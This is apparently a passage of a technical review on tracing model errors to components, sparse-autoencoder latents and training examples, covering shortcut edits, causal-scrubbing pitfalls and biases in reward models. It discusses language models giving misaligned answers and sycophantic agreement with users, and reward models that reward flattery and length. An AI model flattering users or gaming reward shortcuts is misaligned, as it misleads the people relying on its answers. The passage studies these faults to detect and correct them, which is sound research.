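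The edits for shared faults are more informative because the researchers tested them on images they hadn't used to choose the components. For two datasets, the goal was to raise accuracy on the group where the model did worst. These were Waterbirds, the bird task mentioned earlier, in which backgrounds act as a shortcut, and CelebA, which contains photographs of celebrities' faces. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* also describes a planted shortcut, a blue square in half of the training images of airplanes. The last fault is that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, often misclassifies an object when someone writes a misleading word over the picture.

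| Fault | Components removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 210 (0.9%) | 64% | 83% |
| CelebA, worst group | 26 (0.1%) | 47% | 85% |
| Blue square added to test images | 25 (1.1%) | 37% | 84% |
| Misleading words added by computer | 300 (0.4%) | 51% | 89% |
| Real misleading words in photographs | The same 300 | 54% | 86% |

Only the CelebA edit noticeably reduced overall accuracy, which fell 5 points from 96%. The CLIP edit also worked on photographs with real words in them, even though the researchers had chosen which components to edit using images with words added by computer.

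The blue-square result is the best evidence that an edit reduced spurious reliance, because the researchers compared pairs of images that differed only in the square. The correlation between the model's outputs for the two images in a pair rose from 0.41 to 0.92. However, they chose the filters using ten such pairs, which they could only do because they already knew the shortcut. For Waterbirds and CelebA, they needed 20 examples from each group, so someone had already identified the groups.

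These experiments also don't show that attributing errors is better than attributing outputs. With two classes, as in Waterbirds, anyone who knows the labels could attribute the output, reverse the signs where necessary, and choose the same filters. This is the same equivalence as for influence functions, except that here it holds for ablations of any size.

Later work has used ideas similar to those in COAR (2024). *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) also edits a Waterbirds model, using ten cleaned images to reduce its reliance on the background. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies random interventions and a linear fit to the steps of a language model's written reasoning instead of its internal parts.

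### Tracing misaligned answers to sparse-autoencoder latents

A language model's neurons are often hard to interpret, so researchers may instead use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few directions, called latents, from a very large set. Many latents correspond to recognisable concepts. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, looked for the latents behind unwanted answers from OpenAI's models.

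They start with a prompt to which the model sometimes gives a misaligned answer and sometimes an acceptable one. Let $L$ be the loss on one of these answers, $a_t$ the model's activations at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar a$ the average activations over many prompts, $d_i$ the direction of latent $i$, and $g_t$ the gradient of $L$ with respect to $a_t$. If mean ablation replaces the activation along $d_i$ with its average, the loss changes by approximately

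$$\Delta L_{i,t} \approx -(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big).$$

A large positive value means the latent was unusually active and made the answer more likely. The same gradient is used for every latent, so the calculation is feasible even for a sparse autoencoder with two million of them. The researchers average the values over the prompt's tokens and subtract the result for the acceptable answer from the result for the misaligned one. They average these differences over many pairs of answers. The subtraction removes much of what the two answers have in common, such as their topic.

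Because the model wrote both answers itself, the only label here is the judgement that one is acceptable and the other isn't.

The approximation can be poor if the gradient changes between the actual activation and the average. Suppose that the probability of an answer is $1/(1+e^{-x})$, where $x$ is the activation along a latent's direction, and that $x$ is 4 for this prompt and 0 on average. Mean ablation would raise the loss by 0.68, but the formula gives only 0.07, because the gradient is small when the probability is close to 1. For such cases, Dupre la Tour and Mossing suggest more elaborate methods, including Integrated Gradients.

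### What steering the latents did

The first model that Dupre la Tour and Mossing studied had learned to give inaccurate health information and showed emergent misalignment, which the previous section traced to training examples. They collected 35 pairs of answers and selected the 100 latents with the largest differences in attribution. The words most closely associated with these latents included "outrage", "fraudulent" and "immoral". For the second model, which sometimes agreed with users' beliefs when it shouldn't have, they used 148 pairs.

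The researchers tested each latent by steering, which means adding or subtracting a multiple of its direction in the model's activations while the model writes. GPT-5 graded the resulting answers. In both cases, subtracting many of the selected latents made the faulty model behave better, and adding them to a separate, well-behaved model made it behave worse.

The same latent ranked first for both faults. Adding it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable agreement by 40%, more than any other latent the researchers tested. The texts that activated it most strongly were heated political arguments, and they called it the "provocative" feature. Steering shows that this latent can affect both faults, but the latent doesn't specifically represent bad health advice or excessive agreement.

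*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an earlier OpenAI study, selected latents by how much their activation increased when a model was fine-tuned on bad advice. It chose 1,000 candidates from 2.1 million latents and used steering to narrow them to ten, including a "toxic persona" latent that strongly controlled misalignment. This approach needs a version of the model without the fault. It can also select latents that changed during fine-tuning but have no effect on the unwanted behaviour.

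Dupre la Tour and Mossing found that the top 100 latents by attribution included more that could steer the model in either direction than the top 100 by change in activation, and had a larger average effect. But one ranking used attributions for good and bad answers from a single model, while the other used activations from two models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of attribution. It does show that one can find effective latents without a second model.

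Guo, Li and Chen (2026) make a more direct comparison in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, where they explain the log probability of an answer (the negative of its loss) in four language models. In one example, two latents always have the same activation, but only changing the second would affect the output. A method based on correlation still gives the first latent full credit. A latent for a hospital tag could get credit in the same way if the tag always appeared with a real sign of disease.

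The gradient estimate correctly predicted whether the log probability would rise or fall for 91% to 97% of the ablations that had any effect. A prediction based on correlations between activations and outputs was right for only 17% to 35%, partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The gradient estimate was also accurate for small amounts of steering. But when they steered with five times a latent's maximum observed activation, the error was usually more than half the size of the estimate, so an engineer planning a large edit has to test it at full strength.

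### Loss recovered and rare cases

Researchers also use the loss to score explanations of how a model works. In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, they replace the model's internal activations with activations from other inputs, but only where the explanation implies that the replacement shouldn't matter. If the explanation is right, the average loss should stay the same. The score is the percentage of loss recovered,

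$$100 \times \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}},$$

where $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is the loss after the replacements and $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after shuffling the correct labels.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried this on a small network that checks whether the parentheses in a sequence are balanced. Redwood's most detailed explanation recovered 72% of the loss, but the loss after the replacements was about 1.22, higher than the 0.57 from always predicting the overall frequency of balanced sequences. The percentage looks high because shuffling the labels gives a confident model an extremely high loss.

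More seriously, a wrong explanation can recover all of the loss. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* calls this "cancellation", because the replacements improve the model's answers on some inputs and worsen them on others. In one example, the correct answer is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, but the model returns the first bit. The false explanation that the model returns the second bit recovers 100% of the loss, since either rule is right half the time.

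Cancellation can also hide a shortcut. Suppose that a model diagnoses arthritis using only the hospital tag, and a researcher believes that it looks at the knee. The test data contain 500 arthritic and 500 healthy knees, and the tag points to the wrong diagnosis for ten of each. To test the explanation, the researcher replaces every radiograph with a random one that has the same diagnosis. Each replacement has a 2% chance of having a misleading tag, so the expected numbers of mistakes are:

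| Original radiographs | Number | Mistakes before replacement | Expected mistakes after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | 980 | 0 | 19.6 |
| Conflicting | 20 | 20 | 0.4 |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |

The explanation is completely wrong but is expected to recover 100% of the loss. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method can confuse two features that are highly correlated in the data.

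Comparing the model's outputs before and after the replacements prevents the cancellation but doesn't reveal the mistake clearly. Only about 39 of the 1,000 predictions would change, so the explanation would still seem 96% accurate. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* recommends looking at the loss on individual cases. In this example, 20 cases would stand out because the model got them wrong, though the explanation implies that it should have got nearly all of them right.

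### When an ablation has little effect

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant, because other components may make up for its absence. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this apparent self-repair comes from components that were already opposing the ablated one. Suppose one component adds 10 to the correct-class margin, and a second responds by subtracting 4. Removing the first also removes this response, so the margin falls by only 6.

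Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, they found one or two neurons that accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer. They gradually weakened and then reversed the signal from these neurons while measuring the contributions of 81 other components. The contributions of 68 components changed roughly linearly with the signal, and 52 of those 68 opposed the main neurons' effect. They had selected components associated with words for truth or falsity, so these proportions may not hold for others.

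A component that counteracts others can look harmful in the intact model but become helpful after an edit, so attributions computed before the edit may be wrong afterwards. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) addresses the related problem of backup heads by comparing each attention head's effect in the intact model with its effect after the main heads are removed. In one test, this raised the AUC for identifying backup heads from 0.665 to 0.941.

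However, an ablation may have no effect simply because the component doesn't matter. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found an attention head that focused on the top-left corner, where hospitals often print text, in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. They removed the same head from a classifier trained to diagnose X-rays. This changed 4.9% of the diagnoses for images where the head had focused on the corner and 5.2% for the others. Removing two more heads changed 9.8% and 11.7%, respectively.

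Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the classifier must store the shortcut in many places. But they originally found the head in a network trained on everyday photographs, and that training gave the network no basis for associating hospital text with disease. When they digitally erased the text, the head attended more to the lungs, but they did not test whether the diagnosis changed. The results are therefore equally consistent with a classifier that doesn't use the text. Erasing the text and comparing the diagnoses would be a better test of spurious reliance than removing heads.

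### Whether a component represents the shortcut

If removing a component reduces an error, the component contributes to that error, but it may also have other uses. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) attributes the gap between a model's scores for a true answer and a wrong one to the model's neurons and attention heads. It looks separately for components that respond to pressure from a user and components that respond to evidence from a user. According to its title, suppressing the tendency to give in to users can also make a model worse at revising its answers for good reasons.

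Showing that a component represents a shortcut also requires changing the input. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) uses pairs of inputs that differ in exactly one attribute, such as an image with and without an object. A latent that represents the attribute should become more active when the attribute is added and less active when it is removed. A latent for a hospital tag should respond to the tag and not to other changes in the radiograph.

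In COAR's blue-square experiment, some of the 25 filters might have detected airplanes in general instead of the square. Removing them would still stop the model from calling other objects airplanes, but it would also make the model worse at recognising real ones. Accuracy on images without the square fell from 89% to 88%. Because airplanes make up a tenth of the test images, a ten-point fall in accuracy on airplanes alone could account for that drop. The edit clearly reduced the model's reliance on the square, but to establish what the filters detect, one would have to measure their activations on images with and without the square.

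Finally, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. An untrained network is therefore a useful control, alongside a model trained without the shortcut.

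## Evidence from reward models

Developers train language models to write answers that a reward model scores highly. If the reward model uses length as a shortcut, the language model learns to write longer answers whether or not they are better. The correct label is a person's judgement, so a bias in that judgement can distort both the reward model and the loss used to check it.

### How reward models learn shortcuts

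Each training example has a prompt, two answers, and a label for the answer that a person preferred. The model gives each answer a score $r$, and the loss on the pair is

$$L = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

The margin $m$ is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and $\sigma(m)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the label. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, approaches zero as $m$ grows, and exceeds 0.69 when the rejected answer scores higher. Any feature that predicts people's choices can lower this loss, even one unrelated to quality.

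Length is the best-known example. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite earlier work in which people preferred the longer answer in 56% to 63% of pairs across open datasets. In that work, models trained on those data turned this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and reward. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports such imbalances for several features in Skywork, a widely used preference dataset, and finds that preference models often rely on these features more than people do.

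*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which a spurious feature gains influence. It may predict the preferred answer directly, or it may be correlated with a genuine sign of quality and take over some of that sign's predictive power. Both depend on the source of the comparisons, so they remain even with unlimited data from that source.

Other flaws originate before preference training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on two language models, Llama and Gemma. The Llama models start with a bias towards words related to agency, and the Gemma models towards words related to communion, or connection with others. The difference shrinks during preference training but can persist even with very large datasets. Ranking the later training examples can't identify a source in earlier training, as with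 the behaviours that Rosser and Lee tried to filter out.

### Which shortcuts persist

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them among the best available. On school mathematics questions, they compared an incorrect answer with a concise correct one (171 words on average) and a padded correct one (477 words). An older model chose the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models chose it less often, probably because their developers had overcorrected when selecting training data to remove the preference for length.

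All five models also penalised uncertainty. When a correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. To test for flattery, the researchers used only questions that a model could answer correctly, and added a user's suggestion to each one. When the suggestion was wrong, the models preferred an answer that agreed with it 24% to 63% of the time. A model from the Allen Institute for AI did best of the five when the user was right, choosing the correct answer 99.6% of the time, but it preferred the answer that agreed with the user 58% of the time when the user was wrong. Relying on the user's suggestion would therefore improve a model's score on a test set in which users are usually right.

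Fein and colleagues reduced biases related to length, uncertainty and answer position by removing one or a few directions from a model's activations. When they applied this method to flattery, it also reduced agreement with users who were right, or had other drawbacks.

Work on new remedies suggests that familiar shortcuts are still a problem. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) targets length and flattery, while *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also covers the number of paragraphs. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), correcting one bias can redirect training pressure towards another.

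The direction of a bias can also differ between models. In *reward-lens* (2026), one model penalised confident wording and heavy formatting, while another rewarded both. Each result rests on only two pairs of answers, so the effect sizes are very unreliable, but an auditor evidently can't assume every reward model favours longer or more elaborate answers.

### One pair with two possible labels

Suppose the shorter of two answers is better. Its quality adds 1 to its margin over the longer answer, and the reward model's preference for length subtracts 2. The margin is −1, so the model scores the longer answer higher and its loss is 1.313, compared with 0.693 if it used neither feature.

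To compute Shapley values on the loss, we also need the loss with each feature alone. With quality alone the margin is 1 and the loss is 0.313, and with length alone the margin is −2 and the loss is 2.127. Adding length first raises the loss by 1.434, and adding it second raises the loss by 1.000, so its share is the average, +1.217. The same calculation gives quality a share of −0.597, so the method correctly attributes the error to length.

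Now suppose that a labeller who likes long answers marked the longer one as preferred. The model and its scores are the same, but every margin changes sign:

| Label | Loss with neither | Quality only | Length only | Both | Quality's share | Length's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter answer preferred (correct) | 0.693 | 0.313 | 2.127 | 1.313 | −0.597 | +1.217 |
| Longer answer preferred (biased) | 0.693 | 1.313 | 0.127 | 0.313 | +0.403 | −0.783 |

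With the biased label, quality appears harmful and length appears helpful. An engineer who acted on this result would make the model worse. For both labels, output attribution shows that length moves the margin twice as far as quality does, and in the opposite direction.

Error attribution can still identify length as harmful when some labels are biased towards longer answers. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, quality and length have the same effects as before, and all the labels are correct. Length's average share is then +0.24, so it looks harmful. The average falls to about zero if the labeller wrongly chooses the longer answer in 30% of the pairs where the shorter one is better, and at higher rates length looks helpful. Random mistakes would matter less than this bias, because some of them would favour shorter answers.

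The problem also affects attribution to training examples. Suppose the shorter answer in each pair is one unit better and one unit shorter, and the model gives quality a weight of 1 and length a weight of 2. At a single checkpoint with learning rate η, a training pair with the biased label has a TracIn score of −0.39η on a correctly labelled test pair, so it looks harmful. If the test pair also has the biased label, the score is +0.14η, and the same training pair looks helpful. Error attribution therefore needs test labels that are more reliable than the training labels being checked.

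### Finding biased labels with influence functions

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested this approach on a reward model with eight billion parameters. They used 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's public data on helpful answers and planted two labeller biases in separate experiments. They changed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers in one experiment, and 4.17% in the other to favour answers that other language models had rated as more sycophantic (flattering or agreeing with the user).

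They then estimated how much each training pair raised or lowered the loss on a trusted validation set. The validation set for length had 2,629 pairs in which the preferred answer was helpful and short, and the one for flattery had 171 in which it was helpful and objective. These estimates detected the changed labels with an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.711 for flattery. Detectors based on the model's uncertainty, or on the distance between training and validation pairs, had AUCs of about 0.6.

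Min and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to choose the more helpful answer in each pair. At the same false-alarm rate, influence functions detected 5.3% more of the changed labels than GPT-4o for length and 14.8% more for flattery. Correcting the labels with the most harmful scores and retraining improved accuracy, but the researchers measured this on the same kind of trusted pairs they had used to find the labels.

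Detection accuracy depended heavily on the validation set. Fifty pairs were enough for accurate detection if they addressed the right bias, while an unfiltered validation set did worse. Trusted pairs from HelpSteer2, a different preference dataset, gave an AUC of only 0.620. Someone had to suspect a length bias before collecting pairs in which the better answer was short, so the experiment shows that influence functions can locate the source of a suspected bias, but it is weaker evidence that they can uncover unknown ones.

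The method also found wrong labels that nobody had planted. The researchers took the 100 pairs in the original data that most increased the loss on the concise set, and asked people to judge them again. The results were:

| Pairs examined | Label wrong | Label correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the most harmful scores | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 chosen at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

Automatically changing all 100 labels would have corrected 47 errors but introduced 38, so the ranking is more useful for deciding which pairs people should review.

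These results don't show that the loss itself gives an advantage. A preference pair has two possible labels, so the equivalence for two-class models applies, and using the loss matters only because it gives more weight to the trusted pairs that the model gets wrong. Min and colleagues didn't test whether this weighting helped. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) finds that plain gradient similarity is better than influence functions at identifying helpful pairs but possibly worse at identifying harmful ones.

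### Improving a labeller's strategy

In another experiment, Min and colleagues simulated an expert, Alice, who could label only 432 pairs, and a non-expert, Bob, who labelled 8,218. Each judged answers by a weighted sum of scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Alice gave verbosity a weight of −0.33, so she preferred the less wordy of two otherwise equal answers. Bob's weights differed from Alice's, and the researchers tried five sets of them.

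They trained a reward model on Bob's labels and computed how each of his pairs affected the loss on Alice's. They then trained a simple classifier to learn how the four scores differed between his helpful and harmful pairs, and used the result to adjust his weights. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, and the accuracy of a reward model trained on his labels rose by 2.2%. Adjustments based on the distance between pairs made the results worse.

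This goes further than detecting wrong labels, because it gives a labeller a reason to judge future answers differently. But Alice and Bob saw the same scores for each answer and disagreed only about how important those scores were. Real labellers may disagree about whether an answer is correct. They would also have to work out from a few examples how to change their judgements, without a classifier to adjust their weights.

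### Reweighting pairs to reduce style bias

*Patterning in Practice* contains the closest test so far of error attribution on a current kind of reward model. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs, the incorrect answer does in Hard pairs, and the styles match in Normal pairs. Easy pairs are therefore agreeing cases for length and formatting, and Hard pairs are conflicting cases.

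The researchers trained a reward model with nine billion parameters on about 75,000 Skywork pairs. It chose the correct answer in 87.6% of Easy pairs but only 42.4% of Hard ones, which is worse than guessing. To attribute the losses on these groups, they sampled many slightly altered versions of the model that still fitted the training data. For a training pair with loss $\ell_j$ and a benchmark group with loss $\phi$, they computed

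$$\chi_j = -\operatorname{Cov}(\phi,\, \ell_j - L_n),$$

where $L_n$ is the average training loss. If versions that do unusually well on the training pair also tend to do well on the Hard group, $\chi_j$ is negative, which means that giving the pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. This is closely related to the Bayesian influence function mentioned earlier.

They then calculated the smallest set of weight changes that should raise the Easy loss and lower the other two. For 5.3% of the pairs the new weight was negative, so they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. In a second experiment, they set separate targets for five types of prompt, making 15 groups in all. After retraining, the accuracies were:

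| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted, 3 groups | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted, 15 groups | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

With three groups, the gap between Easy and Hard pairs fell from 45 points to 17, which is good evidence that the model relied less on style. Accuracy on Normal pairs barely changed, so the model didn't get better at judging content. The gap disappeared on ordinary conversation, but Hard accuracy on code stayed at about 29%.

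Reweighting the pairs by length alone did much worse. It overcorrected, making the model more accurate on Hard pairs than on Easy ones, and greatly reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark. The attributed losses therefore contained useful information beyond the name of the shortcut. The comparison doesn't show whether attributing the model's outputs would have provided the same information.

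As a side effect, three-group reweighting lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on the Easy pairs for safety prompts that look risky but deserve a full answer. The researchers suspected that the drop came from training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. They found 2,112 such pairs whose preferred answer was more than twice as long. The average weight of these pairs had fallen to 0.27, compared with 0.97 overall. When the researchers reset those weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the improvement on Hard pairs remained. This is a rare case in which retraining largely confirmed a specific explanation drawn from an attribution.

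Wang and colleagues attributed losses on RM-Bench and also used it as their main measure of success, so some of the improvement may be specific to that benchmark. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, and it has shortcuts too. Ravuru and Srivastava used the pattern search described earlier to show that length and formatting predict the label in one of its subsets, and that apologetic refusals predict it perfectly in the safety subset. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test set of conflicting cases from public votes in which people preferred the shorter or less formatted answer.

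Computing the attributions took about 2,000 hours on high-end GPUs. Reusing the weights improved Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 points on a larger one, but only 2.8 points on a Llama model.

### Measuring reliance with ties

Moya and colleagues use ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ only in spurious features, so they don't need a preferred answer. A model that ignores those features should give both answers the same score, so the average squared margin over a set of ties measures spurious reliance directly. In the example above, a tie between answers that differ by one unit of length would have a margin of 2, however the labeller had voted on other pairs.

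Adding ties, in which each answer is equally likely to count as preferred, to the training data reduces the reliance. To choose the best ties, the researchers derived a formula for each tie's influence on the average squared margin. In a simple model where they could check the formula, it correctly predicted in 99.8% of cases whether adding a tie would increase or decrease the reliance. This method is output attribution because it explains the size of a score difference instead of a mistake.

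The researchers also tried a method that needs less computation, which selects the ties with the largest margins. They tested both methods on a language model with one billion parameters, using direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on preferences without a separate reward model. In one task, the model recommended hotels, and features such as the building's age predicted the better hotel in training but the worse one in testing. With 500 ties, accuracy was 92.1% when they selected ties by largest margin and 74.6% when they selected them at random. In a task with emojis as the shortcut, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. Selecting ties by influence did no better than selecting them by margin in either task.

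The method can be used without knowing which answer people should prefer, but someone has to name the spurious features and change them without affecting the answer's quality. This is easy for emojis and much harder for flattery, because removing the agreement may also change whether the answer is correct.

### Reward models that ignore the image

A shortcut can also be an entire type of input. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied reward models that score answers to questions about images. They trained each model on one of three datasets and tested it on all three. Average accuracy was 91.4% on new examples from the training dataset but 68.1% on the other two datasets.

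Removing the images at test time reduced accuracy on the familiar datasets by only 2.8 points, so the models could evidently choose the preferred answer from the text alone. In one dataset, the creators had made the rejected answers by adding false details to correct ones, and the rejected answers often included descriptions unrelated to the question. A model could learn to penalise such descriptions without using the image.

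To measure the effect on unfamiliar data, Li and colleagues trained a second model on text alone. They divided each test set into pairs this model got right and pairs it got wrong, which approximate the agreeing and conflicting cases. The original model was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong. Some of this difference may arise because those pairs are harder or mislabeled, but together with the image-removal test it is strong evidence of a shortcut.

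Length explained only part of the text-only models' accuracy, which remained high after the researchers balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers. Giving more weight to training pairs on which the text-only model did poorly raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%. This approach uses errors to find informative examples, but it doesn't attribute the loss to anything. Someone has to suspect that the model is relying on the text, but doesn't have to identify which words or patterns are involved.

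### Searching for wrongly scored answers

Existing test sets may not contain the cases that reveal a shortcut, so Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model to generate such cases. Their method, REFORM, starts with a language model that usually writes good answers. At each step, it considers the most likely next tokens and chooses one that lowers the reward while keeping the text fluent. The result should be a good answer with an unfairly low score. A second language model, trained to write bad answers, produces ones with unfairly high scores.

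The researchers generated variants for the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which they considered the most influential. This is roughly the opposite of choosing pairs by self-influence. They kept the variants that the reward model ranked incorrectly and added them to the training data, making it about 10% larger. The new reward models were on average more robust to unnecessary text and to repeated or misspelled harmful phrases, but slightly less robust to capital letters in one comparison. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other.

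Pathmanathan and Huang point out that the search finds failures without explaining them, so error attribution could be a natural next step. The labels for the generated answers would still need checking, because the model that writes the "good" answers learned from the same preferences as the reward model. If those preferences favour long answers, both models may share the bias, and the search may not flag it as a failure.

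### Decomposing scores with sparse autoencoders

Several methods explain a reward model's scores through the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Reward models usually compute the score as a weighted sum of their final activations, so replacing those activations with latents gives an approximate sum

$$r \approx b + \sum_i \omega_i f_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, $\omega_i$ is its effect on the score, and $b$ is a constant. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, while *IR³* (2026) first reconstructs a reward function and then produces a similar scorecard. *SAFER* (2025) looks for latents related to safety by comparing preferred and rejected answers.

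Attributing the loss wouldn't improve the ranking of these latents for a single pair. Each latent adds a fixed amount to the margin, so the latents that lower the margin most also have the largest Shapley values on the loss. Anyone who knows the label can read this order from the scorecard.

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* applies such an analysis to a model with about seven billion parameters, trained on Anthropic's preference data. The researchers used gradients to select 300 of the 32,000 latents in a layer, then removed them one at a time to measure their actual effects. The model penalised web addresses, repeated text and the phrase "I don't know". It rewarded polite exchanges and admissions that the user was right. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct statement about the capital of France raised its score without improving the answer.

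Removing the relevant latents usually accounted for only part of the change in score. The study also did not include a simpler baseline for comparison. A reader commented that developers already find strong shortcuts, such as length, by reading highly scored answers and testing small edits. The latents may still help by suggesting edits that nobody would otherwise try.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) tests its explanations in a similar way. It proposes reasons for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers, then keeps those that hold up when the answers are changed to test them. The reasons it kept included redundant elaboration, prestigious language, and numerical statements of uncertainty. Fine-tuning on data designed to counter these cues improved three reward models on two tests of bias. Nobody had to specify the cues beforehand, so explaining outputs can reveal unknown shortcuts if someone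 then judges which cues are irrelevant.

Output methods can also repair a model. Wang and colleagues compare their results with SteerRM, which suppresses latents associated with Markdown formatting while the reward model scores an answer. SteerRM required no retraining, and its best reported improvement on Hard pairs was 13.2 points, close to the 14.2 points from reweighting. The two results come from different reward models, so they don't show which approach is better.

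### What each method takes for granted

The methods differ most in the knowledge they require:

| Study | Number examined | What someone must supply | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Loss on trusted pairs | Correct labels on pairs chosen for a suspected bias | Many planted and natural labelling errors |
| Wang and colleagues | Loss on groups of benchmark pairs | Correct labels and control over style | Training pairs that affect style bias |
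| Moya and colleagues | Score difference on ties | The spurious features and equally good answers | Ties that reduce reliance |
| Li and colleagues | Accuracy with and without images | Labels and a suspected type of input | Reliance on text alone |
| Pathmanathan and Huang | Scores of generated answers | Models that reliably write good and bad answers | Failures, without their causes |
| *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* | Score for an answer | A judgement of which latents are irrelevant | Superficial phrases that change the score |

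None of these studies attributed both the loss and the output on the same reward model, using the same pairs and features, but the data for a small test already exist. Another reader of the sparse-autoencoder study counted the training pairs in which only one answer contained a web address beginning with "https://". People had rejected that answer in 940 pairs and preferred it in 199. The 199 pairs are conflicting cases for a model that penalises web addresses, and the reader asked what the latents do when the penalty favours the wrong answer. Comparing loss attribution with output attribution on those pairs would be informative, provided someone first checked whether people had labelled them correctly.
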